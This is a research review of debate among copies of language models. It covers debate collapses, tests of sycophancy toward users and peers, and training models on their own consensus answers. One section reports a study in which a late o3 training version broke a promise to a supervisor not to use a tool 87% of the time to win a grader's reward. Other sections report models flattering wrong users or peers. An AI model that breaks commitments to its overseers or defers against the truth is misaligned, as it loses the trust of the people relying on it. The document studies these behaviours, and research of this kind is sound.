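In three of the six rows, the average copy was more accurate after debate than after self-correction, but the group's vote was less accurate. Voting adds little when debate has already led the copies to the same answer. On GSM-Hard, voting raised Llama's accuracy by 8.8 points after self-correction but only 2.4 after debate. The formula for correlated copies predicts this smaller gain, because correlation reduces the number of effective voters.

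These results suggest that consensus labels for training would be more accurate if each copy revised its answers alone, but training that imitates individual responses might sometimes do better with debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna were puzzled that debate among copies of Qwen did not benefit the group on MMLU-Hard, even though the copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and lost only 12.9% of their right ones. They attribute this to the voting, but much of the explanation is that the two rates apply to different numbers of answers. About 60% of the answers were right, so losing 12.9% of those affected 7.7% of all answers, while correcting 18.9% of the wrong ones affected 7.6%.

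### The balance of collapse and correction

Li and colleagues recorded how often three rounds of debate overturned the initial majority. They found 253 debate collapses in 6,925 debates on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All but two of the collapses came from four small open models, each debating in groups of three copies:

| Model | Debates | Initial majority right | Debate collapses | Corrections |
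|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 50.7% | 86 | 98 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 50.6% | 112 | 174 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 45.3% | 50 | 461 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 28.0% | 3 | 71 |
| Total | 6,525 | | 251 | 804 |

Keeping the initial majority in all these debates would have prevented all 251 collapses but lost all 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. By this count, debate does far more good than harm, but the total depends heavily on Qwen3-4B, which supplied 57% of the corrections. For Llama, the net gain was twelve questions out of 2,003.

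Some of the debates counted as corrections may also not have overturned a majority. When the copies tied, the scoring script chose the tied answer that came first alphabetically. If three copies gave three different answers and the script picked a wrong one, a debate that then settled on the right answer counted as a correction.

Stronger models often had a better balance, but not reliably. GPT-5.4-mini had one collapse and ten corrections in 200 debates. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with a right majority on 82.2% of questions, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77.5%, but debate overturned 11.2% of Haiku's right majorities and only 2.2% of Sonnet's. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Mistral Small 4 had 20 collapses and 21 corrections, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 10 and 47. (Many of DeepSeek's debates lacked a readable initial majority, which may have inflated its corrections.)

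Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers about equally often during debate, but copies of Llama lost a correct majority four times as often as copies of Sonnet did. How often a model changes its answers is therefore a poor indicator of whether the changes help.

### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that copies should revise alone, while Li and colleagues warn against stopping debates. Much of this conflict arises because the studies compared debate with different alternatives.

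The count of 804 lost corrections compares debate with no revision. Debate also improves on no revision in Bertalanič and Fortuna's data. The first vote of their Qwen copies on GSM-Hard was right at most 39.7% of the time, because no copy had the right answer to the remaining questions. After debate, the vote was right 58.8% of the time, though self-correction gained more. Some of the 804 corrections would presumably have happened if the copies had tried again without debating.

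Li and colleagues ran a follow-up that compared debate directly with private revision. They saved the copies' initial answers and continued from them both ways. In private revision, each copy saw only its own last response. Across twelve combinations of model and test, private revision scored 1.4 to 4.8 points lower than debate. Most of that difference arose because copies that revised privately remained split more often, and ties counted as wrong. When a tie that included the right answer earned partial credit, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favor of debate to 0.4 in favor of private revision. Debate's remaining advantage was statistically significant in seven of the twelve cases, but small.

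Copies of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, had 72 collapses and only 22 corrections on difficult math problems. Their accuracy still rose from 78.3% to 81.4%, because 91 of the 207 groups that started without a majority ended with the right answer. Breaking ties is useful, but it is a different skill from overturning a wrong majority. It also matters less in groups of ten, where ties are likely to be rarer. Bertalanič and Fortuna broke ties by adding up the copies' stated confidence.

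The studies differed in several other ways that could explain what remains of the conflict:

- **Randomness.** Bertalanič and Fortuna's main experiments used a sampling temperature of 0.4. When they raised it to 0.7, self-correction on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, while debate scored 61.7%, and the difference was within chance. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the three copies ran at 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.
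- **Instructions.** Li and colleagues told copies to change their answer only if they found "a genuine logical error" in their own reasoning, and otherwise to defend it. Bertalanič and Fortuna asked copies to evaluate their peers' reasoning carefully and then update or keep their answer, which sets a lower bar for switching.
- **Visible reasoning.** Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which can make a long calculation impossible to check.

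The number of peers is a less likely cause. When each Qwen copy saw two peers instead of nine, agreement on MMLU-Hard fell from 90.1% to 81.6%, but accuracy stayed at 60.7%.

Where the two studies tested similar models, their results are close. In Li and colleagues' tests of models in reasoning mode, private revision produced fewer right answers than debate in all eleven cases, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The margins ranged from one question in 1,324 to fifty. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on 100 questions per test. Debate scored 90% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 87% for self-correction, and 72.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 73.6%. Better reasoning may help a copy judge what to accept from its peers, but it also leaves fewer errors to correct. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned at medium instead of low effort, its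 collapses fell from 43 to 33 and its corrections from 78 to 49.

Nobody has run both procedures on the same models and questions, so how much each difference contributes is unknown. But the temperature result suggests that self-correction's six-point advantage on MMLU-Hard is fragile.

### Answers that the scripts could not read

Token limits that cut off replies caused some apparent collapses. Bertalanič and Fortuna first limited responses on MMLU-Hard to 350 tokens. Ministral wrote longer replies after reading those of nine peers, and by the last round 82.2% of its replies reached the limit before stating an answer. Debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points under this limit, but by only 3.3 points when the limit was 1,024 tokens.

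Li and colleagues had the same problem with four newer Qwen models. In thinking mode, correct majorities appeared to collapse 22% to 48% of the time, but most of the responses had stopped before giving a final answer, so the script had used the last option letter it could find. With thinking turned off, the collapse rates were 2.4% to 6.5%.

The same errors would affect training. A copy that loses its reward because its answer was cut off doesn't learn whether to trust its peers, and a stray letter counted as an answer can end up in a consensus label.

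### How many of the switches are due to peers

Some copies switch answers because of a good argument, some to match the majority, and some for no particular reason, as GPT-4o often did in Hao and colleagues' test without peers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's controls support the same conclusion for Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM-Hard, its copies abandoned 6.9% of their right answers during debate, 6.2% when revising alone and 7.1% when reading about unrelated problems, so peers can account for very little of the loss. Debate did increase agreement, from 73.0% when the copies revised alone to 83.5%.

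Ministral failed on GSM-Hard for yet another reason. Its debating copies abandoned right answers 70% of the time, but they also agreed with each other less than copies that worked alone (42.3% against 55.2%). Following a majority would have made them agree more. Unrelated text alone accounted for 17 of the 28 points by which debate trailed self-correction. Long, distracting prompts seem to have impaired this model's arithmetic, and most of the loss would have occurred whatever the peers had said.

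When Hao and colleagues showed copies their peers' answers without any arguments, 36% of the switches to a peer's answer ended on the right one. The copies disagreed on these questions, so the questions were harder than average, but a copy can switch to a peer's answer only when the two disagree. If all these switches had been labeled as successful corrections in a training set, almost two-thirds of the labels would have been wrong.

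How much weight a model gives to the group depends partly on its instructions. Li and colleagues challenged 22 models with counterarguments, half of which came with a claim that most other experts agreed. One version of the prompt told the models that group agreement was irrelevant, and another that group wisdom was often reliable. All 22 changed their answers more often under the second version, but the increase varied widely. Mistral Small 4 went from changing 6.6% of its answers to changing 64.5%, while Qwen3-32B went from 67.5% to 70.0%. The payoff prompt and the personas may have had so little effect because the models they were tried on respond less to instructions, or because making copies switch less often also prevents some switches to correct answers.

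### Telling collapses from corrections without an answer key

Removing collapses from the training data requires a way to tell them apart from corrections, and timing does not seem to provide one. Of Li and colleagues' 253 collapses, 149 began in the first round of debate, which suggests discarding any change of majority that early. The researchers tested this rule on 1,255 debates by restoring the initial majority whenever the first round had overturned it. The rule prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, but these debates included the four Qwen models whose answers had been cut off. When the researchers reran those models with thinking turned off, the rule prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections.

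Disagreement among the initial answers predicts well which right majorities will collapse. But debate can correct a wrong majority only if there is some disagreement, so filtering out contested debates would remove many of the useful ones. It would leave mostly debates in which the copies agreed from the start and had little to learn from each other.

Strong agreement at the end of a debate is also an unreliable sign that the answer is correct. When copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated MMLU-Hard questions, an average of nine out of ten backed the group's final answer, which was wrong 39% of the time. Groups whose copies revised their answers alone agreed less but were wrong only 33% of the time. Choosing between the two sets of labels by level of agreement would therefore have favored the less accurate set.

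## Tests of deference to users and to peers

In a live debate, models disagree more and change their answers more often on hard questions, so the influence of peers is difficult to isolate. Scripted tests avoid this problem because a researcher writes the peers' messages. These tests grew out of research on sycophancy toward users, which many researchers attributed to training with human preferences. If such training also caused deference to peers, copies of a model that train on their own agreement, without human raters, might avoid it. But if a model already defers once it has learned to predict text, it will do so from its first debate.

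### The preference-training account

A chatbot starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Further training, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns it into an assistant. In RLHF, people choose which of two responses they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

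Perez and colleagues (2022) measured sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which later work cites for the finding that sycophancy tends to increase with model size and after preference training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a likely reason for the link to preference training. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

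Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this preference makes a model more sycophantic. Training multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, as it does when the majority answer is rewarded. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with it 20% of the time. If agreeing earns one more point of reward than correcting the user, and the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to just 2.7%. Preference training can therefore amplify a tendency to agree, but it has little effect on a model that almost never agrees.

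Reward models favor agreement with the user on only some questions. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Whether a model becomes more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mix of questions and the reward model.

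### How a scripted test works

Scripted tests of peer pressure follow Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a group of actors all misjudged the length of a line and the one real participant went along about 32% of the time. The version for language models has three steps:

1. The model answers a question alone.
2. The researcher writes messages from several peers, who all give the same wrong answer.
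3. The model reads the question again together with these messages and gives a new answer.

Resistance is the share of right answers that the model keeps when its peers give wrong ones. Researchers can also measure receptivity, the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when its peers give the right ones.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024, on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, with six peers answering before the model. The largest models in five families gave up an average of 23.5% of their right answers when all six peers were wrong. Smaller models often gave up far more:

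| | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Break-even point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3 | 98.7 | 49 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 56.1 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.1 | 70.9 | 46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 14.7 | 35.9 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3 | 32.3 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.2 | 12.0 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 29.0 | 26 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the break-even point. Among disagreements in which either the model or its peers are right, this is how often the peers must be right for the model's switching to do no net harm. A model that always copied its peers would have a break-even point of 50%, and a model with a lower one accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. Qwen2-7B came close to always copying. Llama-3.1-70B rarely gave up a right answer, but it also rarely accepted a correction, so its high resistance reflects a general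 tendency to keep its answers more than an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Weng and colleagues also varied whether the peers had been right in earlier rounds. When the peers had been right and then gave a wrong answer, the five largest models missed 31.3% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. When the peers had been wrong and then gave the right answer, the models missed 47.2%. The paper counts both as conformity, but the second is closer to the opposite, because the models rejected an answer they would have given alone. Llama-3.1-8B did so on 91.2% of the questions it had answered correctly alone.

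These rates count every right answer that turned wrong, including some that might have changed without any peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) checks for this in 23 models. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU and 54.8% on the harder GPQA. Of those abandoned answers, 83.6% on MMLU and 89.4% on GPQA changed to the peers' option. Random changes would have spread across the three wrong options, so most of these switches were due to the peers.

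A single wrong peer had a smaller effect, reversing 11.2% of answers on MMLU and 36.5% on GPQA. When all four peers claimed to be certain, the group's success fell to 18.6% and 48.2%. When they gave reasons, it was 24.9% and 54.9%. The paper concludes that models respond to the content of peers' messages and are less persuaded by claims of certainty. But adding reasons to the bare answers changed the group's success by only 2.1 points on one test and 0.1 on the other, so the bare answers accounted for nearly all of the effect.

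### Users and peers compared

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested the same models under pressure from users and from peers. They used up to 400 humanities questions that a model answered correctly, with more than 80% confidence, when asked alone. Three of the models tested (Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) also played the peers, writing short, persuasive arguments for a wrong answer chosen in advance. These arguments appeared either in the user's message or in the "assistant" turns of the conversation, where a model's own earlier responses normally go. For comparison, a user angrily insisted on the same wrong answer without giving an argument.

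| Right answers that flipped (%) | Insistent user | Three peers, in the user's message | Three peers, in assistant turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 75.8 | 97.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.5 | 87.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.4 | 15.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 8.3 | 43.2 |

The paper's headline range of 44% to 98% comes from Llama, with 44% for an insistent user and 98% for peers whose answers arrive as the output of a software tool.

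Deference to users and deference to peers overlap but are distinct traits. Mistral gave in to both, and Qwen resisted both unless the peers' words appeared in assistant turns. Gemma followed the user more than three times as often as the peers, while Llama did the reverse. The comparison is not entirely fair because the peers gave arguments and the user did not.

The peers' arguments swayed Llama less than the line that followed them. Three anonymous arguments flipped 35.8% of answers, and adding a line stating that all three perspectives agreed on the answer raised this to 81.0%. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the claim of consensus drives the effect, but their further tests suggest that most of the increase came from naming an answer at the end of the prompt. A closing line that stated "the correct answer is" followed by the wrong letter, with no mention of agreement, flipped 69.8%,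 which accounts for about three-quarters of the increase.

With the arguments removed, the bare statement still flipped 64.0% of answers, while a claim that three models agreed flipped only 30.3%. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found the same order in five newer models that handle images as well as text. A bare assertion of a wrong answer produced an average sycophancy rate of 57.9%, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to social consensus. Models therefore seem to discount a consensus they are only told about, but not one whose members' messages they can read, as copies in a debate always can.

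### Deference in base models

Wynn and colleagues attributed harmful switching in debates to sycophancy learned through RLHF. To test this explanation, Kumarappan and Mujoo ran their experiment on the base versions of the four models and compared each with its instruction-tuned version (trained to act as an assistant) on questions that both could answer correctly. The base model flipped at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. Qwen showed the largest reported contrast on these questions. When peers' messages appeared in assistant turns, its base version flipped 92.0% of the time and its tuned version 37.9%.

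Deference can therefore arise without preference training, but later training can greatly reduce or increase it. Three peers in the user's message flipped 56.5% of the Gemma base model's answers and 15.2% of the tuned model's. For Mistral, the rate rose from 58.2% in the base model to 87.2% in the tuned model. These four figures use all the questions that each model knew, so the question sets differ somewhat. The result fits Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which preference training strengthens or weakens a tendency that already exists.

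The nature of this tendency is less clear in a base model, which continues a document rather than taking part in a debate. If three sources in the document have just agreed on A, A is a likely next answer whether or not it is true. Conformity in base models may therefore be one result of a general tendency to repeat answers from earlier in the text. This would also help explain why a bare statement at the end of the prompt worked so well.

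### Where peers' answers take effect

Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find where in the network the peers' messages change the answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32), and each layer updates the numbers that represent the text so far. They ran the model on the same question with and without the peers' messages. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the numbers at the point just before the answer from the run without peers into the run with peers. If copying at a given layer restores the right answer, the peers' harmful influence was already present at that layer, and later layers do not reintroduce it.

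Copying at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because later layers could still draw on the peers' messages and change the answer. Copying at layer 14 restored 38% of the lost probability of the right answer, copying at layer 16 restored 87%, and copying at layer 18 or later restored about 97%. So the peers' answer replaced the right one between layers 14 and 18. The change came through attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier in the text, as expected if the model was picking up the peers' answer. Mistral gave almost the same result.

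User pressure seems to affect Llama through some of the same mechanisms as peer pressure. On calculation-heavy questions, patching located its effect in the same layers. On humanities questions, however, the wrong answer overtook the right one only at about layer 27, far later than with peers. For the base models, the researchers reported no patching results, only the layer at which the wrong answer first became more likely than the right one, which was within two layers of the tuned models' figure.

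The exact flip rates need some caution because they depend on the method. Kumarappan and Mujoo ended each prompt with "The correct answer is (" and classified the model's internal state at layer 25 as closer to the right or the wrong answer. The model wrote no reasoning. In a version with four peers, the flip rate was 80.3% with this ending and 68.0% without it. Recalibrating on 2,000 questions instead of 400 lowered the rate without the ending to 49.3%, but also registered flips 38.5% of the time when all four peers were right. The researchers blame the additional calibration questions, which covered other subjects. The differences between base and tuned models don't rely on this recalibration.

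### Sycophancy and the detection of false statements

A model could agree with a false statement because it fails to detect the error, or because something else overrides the detection. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tried to distinguish these explanations in twelve open models from five companies, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The study ranked attention heads, the small units that perform attention within a layer, by how much their output changed between true and false statements. It ranked them again by how much their output changed between users with right and wrong opinions. A median of 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

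Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging isolated statements only changed from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a user who is wrong. Pandey calls them a circuit shared by sycophancy and lying, but "lying" here covers any false statement, including those the researcher told the model to make, and does not imply an intention to deceive. In the largest models, switching off the heads had no clear effect, perhaps because other heads can do the same job.

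Training changed the models' behavior far more than it changed these heads. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but 51 of the top 72 heads were still shared, compared with 57 before. The preference training that turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr made sycophancy 3.6 times as common and also left the heads largely unchanged. So post-training can quickly raise or lower deference without creating or removing the underlying mechanism. Training on debates might do the same, and a drop in deference might be equally easy to reverse.

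Pandey's account is compatible with Kumarappan and Mujoo's, in which the right answer disappears from the model's internal state, because that state can lose the right answer and still carry a signal that the new one is wrong. If copies carried such a signal when giving in to peers, it could help separate debate collapses from corrections without an answer key. Pandey tested only pressure from users, though, and the signal would not help with errors that all copies share, since no copy would detect them.

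### Peers that share the model's identity

Kumarappan and Mujoo did not test whether peers from a model's own family are more persuasive than others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, varied what a model was told about its peers. Twelve open models faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer, on tasks ranging from comparing lines to multi-step logic. Without any labels, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. Labels changed the rate as follows:

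| Groups named in the prompt | Switched when peers were in the model's own group (%) | Switched when peers were in the other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Two arbitrary colors | 16.4 | 4.2 |

The test in the row on model families most closely resembles a debate among copies. Ten of the twelve models followed peers from their own family more than unlabeled peers, but the average increase of 3.1 points was not statistically significant. It became significant when Soffer and colleagues removed one unusually conformist model, but this is weaker evidence because they excluded the model after seeing the results. Models also discounted peers from another family, and this effect was larger and clearer.

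A model that weighed evidence well would do the opposite, giving less weight to its own family than to other models. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models.

Most debate prompts mention only "other agents", so the label effect may rarely apply. It also shrank when the models reasoned before answering. The rate for unlabeled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the average effect of belonging to the same group was no longer significant. But Soffer and colleagues scripted the peers' answers, so the experiment tested only the label, whereas a real copy's message also resembles the model's own writing. Kumarappan and Mujoo's results suggest this resemblance could matter, since peers were far more persuasive when their words appeared where the model's own responses normally go.

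### Siding with the grader

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also defer to the grader that assigns the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of training makes models follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. These preferences usually agree, so the researchers created a conflict by training two versions of a model on thousands of invented documents. One version's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. Any difference in behavior between the two versions shows whose preferences the model follows.

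The researchers applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks. When the conflict was between users, company leaders and European law, with no grader involved, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training.

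Although Højmark and colleagues did not study peers, their result matters when the grader rewards agreement. In that case, a copy that has learned to pursue reward would try to predict the group's answer. This would look like deference but have a different cause and remedy. Such a copy might argue honestly once it had reason to think the grader rewarded correct answers, whereas a copy with a habit of deferring would still follow its peers. The same method could distinguish the two by using one set of documents in which the grader rewards consensus and another in which it rewards accuracy.

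### From scripted tests to training on dialogues

Scripted tests show that peers' answers can make a model change its own, but the rates at which this happens do not apply directly to debates, because the peers in most of these tests are unanimous and always wrong. In a debate among copies that are usually right, a lone dissenter can become more accurate by following the others. According to the break-even figures, even Qwen2-7B's near-total copying would do no net harm as long as its peers were right in about half of such disagreements.

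Other differences could push the rates either way. Kumarappan and Mujoo chose questions that the models answered confidently, while real disagreements tend to arise on harder questions, where models switch more readily. On the other hand, the peers in their study kept arguing for the same wrong answer, and the models had to answer immediately. Copies in a debate can reason first and may persuade their peers. Many of the models were also small or dated from 2024. Newer models can still give way, at least to users. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average sycophancy rate of 40.1% across five kinds of single-message pressure, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 17.0%.

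The base-model results imply that replacing human raters with consensus labels removes the raters' preference for agreement, but not the model's tendency to repeat answers from earlier in the text. Imitation training may even reinforce this tendency. If a transcript ends with every copy adopting the majority's answer, a model can learn to predict that answer by counting votes in the earlier messages, without checking any of the arguments.

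To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to run scripted tests before and after training, with peers who are right as well as wrong. A model that has learned to judge arguments better should correct more of its wrong answers without abandoning more of its right ones, whereas a model that has learned to defer should do both more often.

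## Experiments that train models on their own debates

Three research groups have trained language models on debates among their own copies, using the majority's answer as the label. All three report that the models became more accurate, mostly on math problems. It is harder to tell whether the copies also became better at correcting each other, because the groups measured accuracy far more thoroughly than they measured which copies gave in to others. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models were small, with at most 14 billion weights.

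### What each method trains on

Subramaniam and colleagues make six copies of a model and train each one separately by imitation. Three are generators, which write first answers, and three are critics, which revise them:

1. Each generator answers the question alone.
2. Each critic receives one generator's answer and a summary of the others, and writes a revised answer.
3. The most common revised answer becomes the label.
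4. Each generator trains on those of its own answers that match the label.
5. Each critic trains on its own sequences of first and revised answers, provided that the last answer matches the label. The researchers set the share of these sequences that begin with a different answer.

The method discards everything else. For comparison, the researchers also trained a single model on the matching responses of all the copies together.

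Srivastava and colleagues let three copies debate for up to five rounds and stop as soon as all of them agree. The agreed answer becomes the label, or the majority's answer if they never agree. The model then trains with GRPO, writing eight new responses to each question. Each response earns

2 · [matches the label] + 0.5 · [correct format] + 0.5 · exp(−length/120),

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and length is in tokens. A correctly formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2.68 points if it matches the label and 0.68 if it doesn't. The researchers also condense each debate into a short rationale, but the rationale does not enter this formula.

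In the published version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues define the label as the answer that the debate produces, rather than one from an answer key. An appendix to the preprint lists an "answer correctness reward" without specifying which answer counts as correct, but the formula implies that it is the consensus.

In Samanta and colleagues' method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers once and answer again. The researchers then separate the final responses that match the majority from those that dissent, and use both groups to train models by imitation, GRPO, DPO or KTO. KTO is similar to DPO, but it learns from individual responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs.

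For a majority response y⁺ and a dissenting response y⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻)) ] ),

where p is the probability under the current model, p_ref is the probability under the frozen reference model, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is 0.1. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the majority response and halves that of the dissenting one, the loss falls only to 0.63, so most of the pressure to separate them remains. The loss also falls if the majority response stays where it is and the dissenting one becomes less likely.

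### What each method does with a dissenter

A model can learn directly to defer to its peers only if it sees their answers during training. Srivastava and colleagues use training prompts that contain only the question, so their method could spread a shared error but gives the model no practice in responding to peers. The same is true of the generators trained by Subramaniam and colleagues. The critics in that study and the models in the main version of MACA do see peers' answers, so they could learn to match the label by copying their peers.

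In the example of 7 + 8 − 3, copy A answers 12, and copies B and C answer 15. The label is 15 whether A gives in or holds out, but the methods treat A's responses differently:

| Method | A gives in (15, 15, 15) | A holds out (12, 15, 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, generators | Drops A's first answer and copies B's and C's | Does the same |
| Imitation, critics | Copies A's move from 12 to 15 as a successful correction | Drops A's responses |
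| GRPO | Rewards new responses that answer 15 | Does the same |
| DPO | Has no dissenter to form a pair, so skips the debate | Prefers each 15 to A's 12 |
| KTO | Labels all three final responses as desirable | Labels A's 12 as undesirable |

Imitation can therefore treat a copy that gave in to the majority as one that corrected a mistake, while DPO and KTO train the model against a copy that kept its dissenting answer, even if that answer was right. Much of MACA's effect seems to have come from this pressure against dissent. Samanta and colleagues observed that the majority responses stayed about as likely as before or became slightly more likely, while the dissenting ones became much less likely. They conclude that training mainly discourages minority responses.

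One of their transcripts from an untrained model shows how this could go wrong. A couple has a flight at 8 p.m., must check in two hours early and needs an hour to get to the terminal. Asked for the latest time to leave home, the copies first answered 7 p.m., 9 p.m. and 5 p.m. After reading the other answers, the first copy switched to 9 p.m., an hour after takeoff. The third kept the right answer, 5 p.m., and explained that the others were adding the travel time when they should have worked backwards. 9 p.m. still won the vote, so DPO would treat the correct explanation as an example to avoid.

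Majority responses are still right more often than dissenting ones. In an analysis of 742 problems, the researchers found rates of 68.0% and 28.1%, respectively. But this means that more than a quarter of the responses that training makes less likely were right.

### A prompt that discourages copying

Srivastava and colleagues tried to reduce deference before training began, since debates in which fewer copies give in should produce better labels. They used a critique prompt to make each agent look for errors in every solution, including its own, and then defend its answer, correct it or explain why it agrees with another agent. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the sycophancy rate fell from 0.28 to 0.13, and three-agent debates became 3.7 points more accurate on average.

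The drop in sycophancy is hard to interpret. The measure counts agents that switch to a peer's wrong answer without adding new reasoning, and the method requires an agent to add a new step whenever it switches. An agent that gave in but added a line of justification would therefore no longer count as sycophantic. The gain in accuracy doesn't have this problem and suggests that the prompt did improve the debates.

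### Accuracy after one round of training

Subramaniam and colleagues trained on 500 questions and tested on another 500. On MATH, a set of competition problems from which they took the three easiest levels, the results were:

| Accuracy on MATH (%) | One untrained copy | Untrained debate | Debate, one trained model | Debate, separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
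| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

Training a single model on the debates improved later debates by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and training separate models added another 2.0 to 5.0. Most of these scores have a standard error of about two points, so the individual differences are uncertain, but all are positive. Untrained copies of Llama-3 that were told their roles reached 50.8% accuracy, no better than ordinary debate, so separate weights seem to matter more than separate instructions.

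Srivastava and colleagues mainly tested their trained models alone, since they wanted one answer to replace a whole debate. On GSM-Plus, six trained models scored an average of 8.9 points higher than their untrained versions and 2.4 points higher than debates among untrained copies.

These headline scores are probably too favorable. The researchers trained each model in six runs with different combinations of temperature and training length, and for five of the six models, the headline score on GSM8K equals the best score from those runs. If they chose the runs by these scores, they used an answer key to select the results, though not to train the models. Two of the headline scores on GSM-Plus are higher than any score listed for the same model's six runs. Of the 36 listed runs, 32 improved on the untrained model on GSM-Plus, but only 17 did so on GSM8K. All six Qwen-7B runs scored below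 the untrained model's 90.7% on GSM8K.

Accuracy fell almost to zero in three runs on GSM8K. Llama-3B dropped from 72.6% to 2.7% in one run and 3.3% in another, and Llama-8B dropped from 81.7% to 0.15%. The researchers attribute such drops to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses skills it had before, and recommend a lower temperature. However, two of the three drops occurred at the lower of the two temperatures they tried.

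Learned conformity is an unlikely cause of these failures. Debates among untrained copies of the two models were right 74% and 82% of the time, so most of the consensus labels were probably right too. A model that gets nearly every question wrong would therefore fail to match most of those labels, even though it was rewarded for matching them. Garbled or unreadable output would be a better explanation.

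The groups found different training methods to work best. Srivastava and colleagues raised Qwen-3B's score on GSM-Plus from 61.8% to 69.5% with GRPO and to 64.3% with DPO, while imitation lowered it to 58.3%. In the debate experiments of Samanta and colleagues, DPO or KTO came first in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. GRPO can produce large gains without using the dissenters' responses, so training against dissenters does not seem necessary for improvement.

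### Gains from finishing within the token limit

The largest gains come from MACA. After DPO training, Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH rose from 22.9% to 46.0% when it answered alone, and from 32.8% to 59.7% in debate. But Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and their untrained models often reached the limit before giving an answer. Qwen-2B, for example, failed to finish 82.8% of its responses on MATH. An unfinished response cannot match the majority's answer, so training on consensus also trains a model to write shorter responses.

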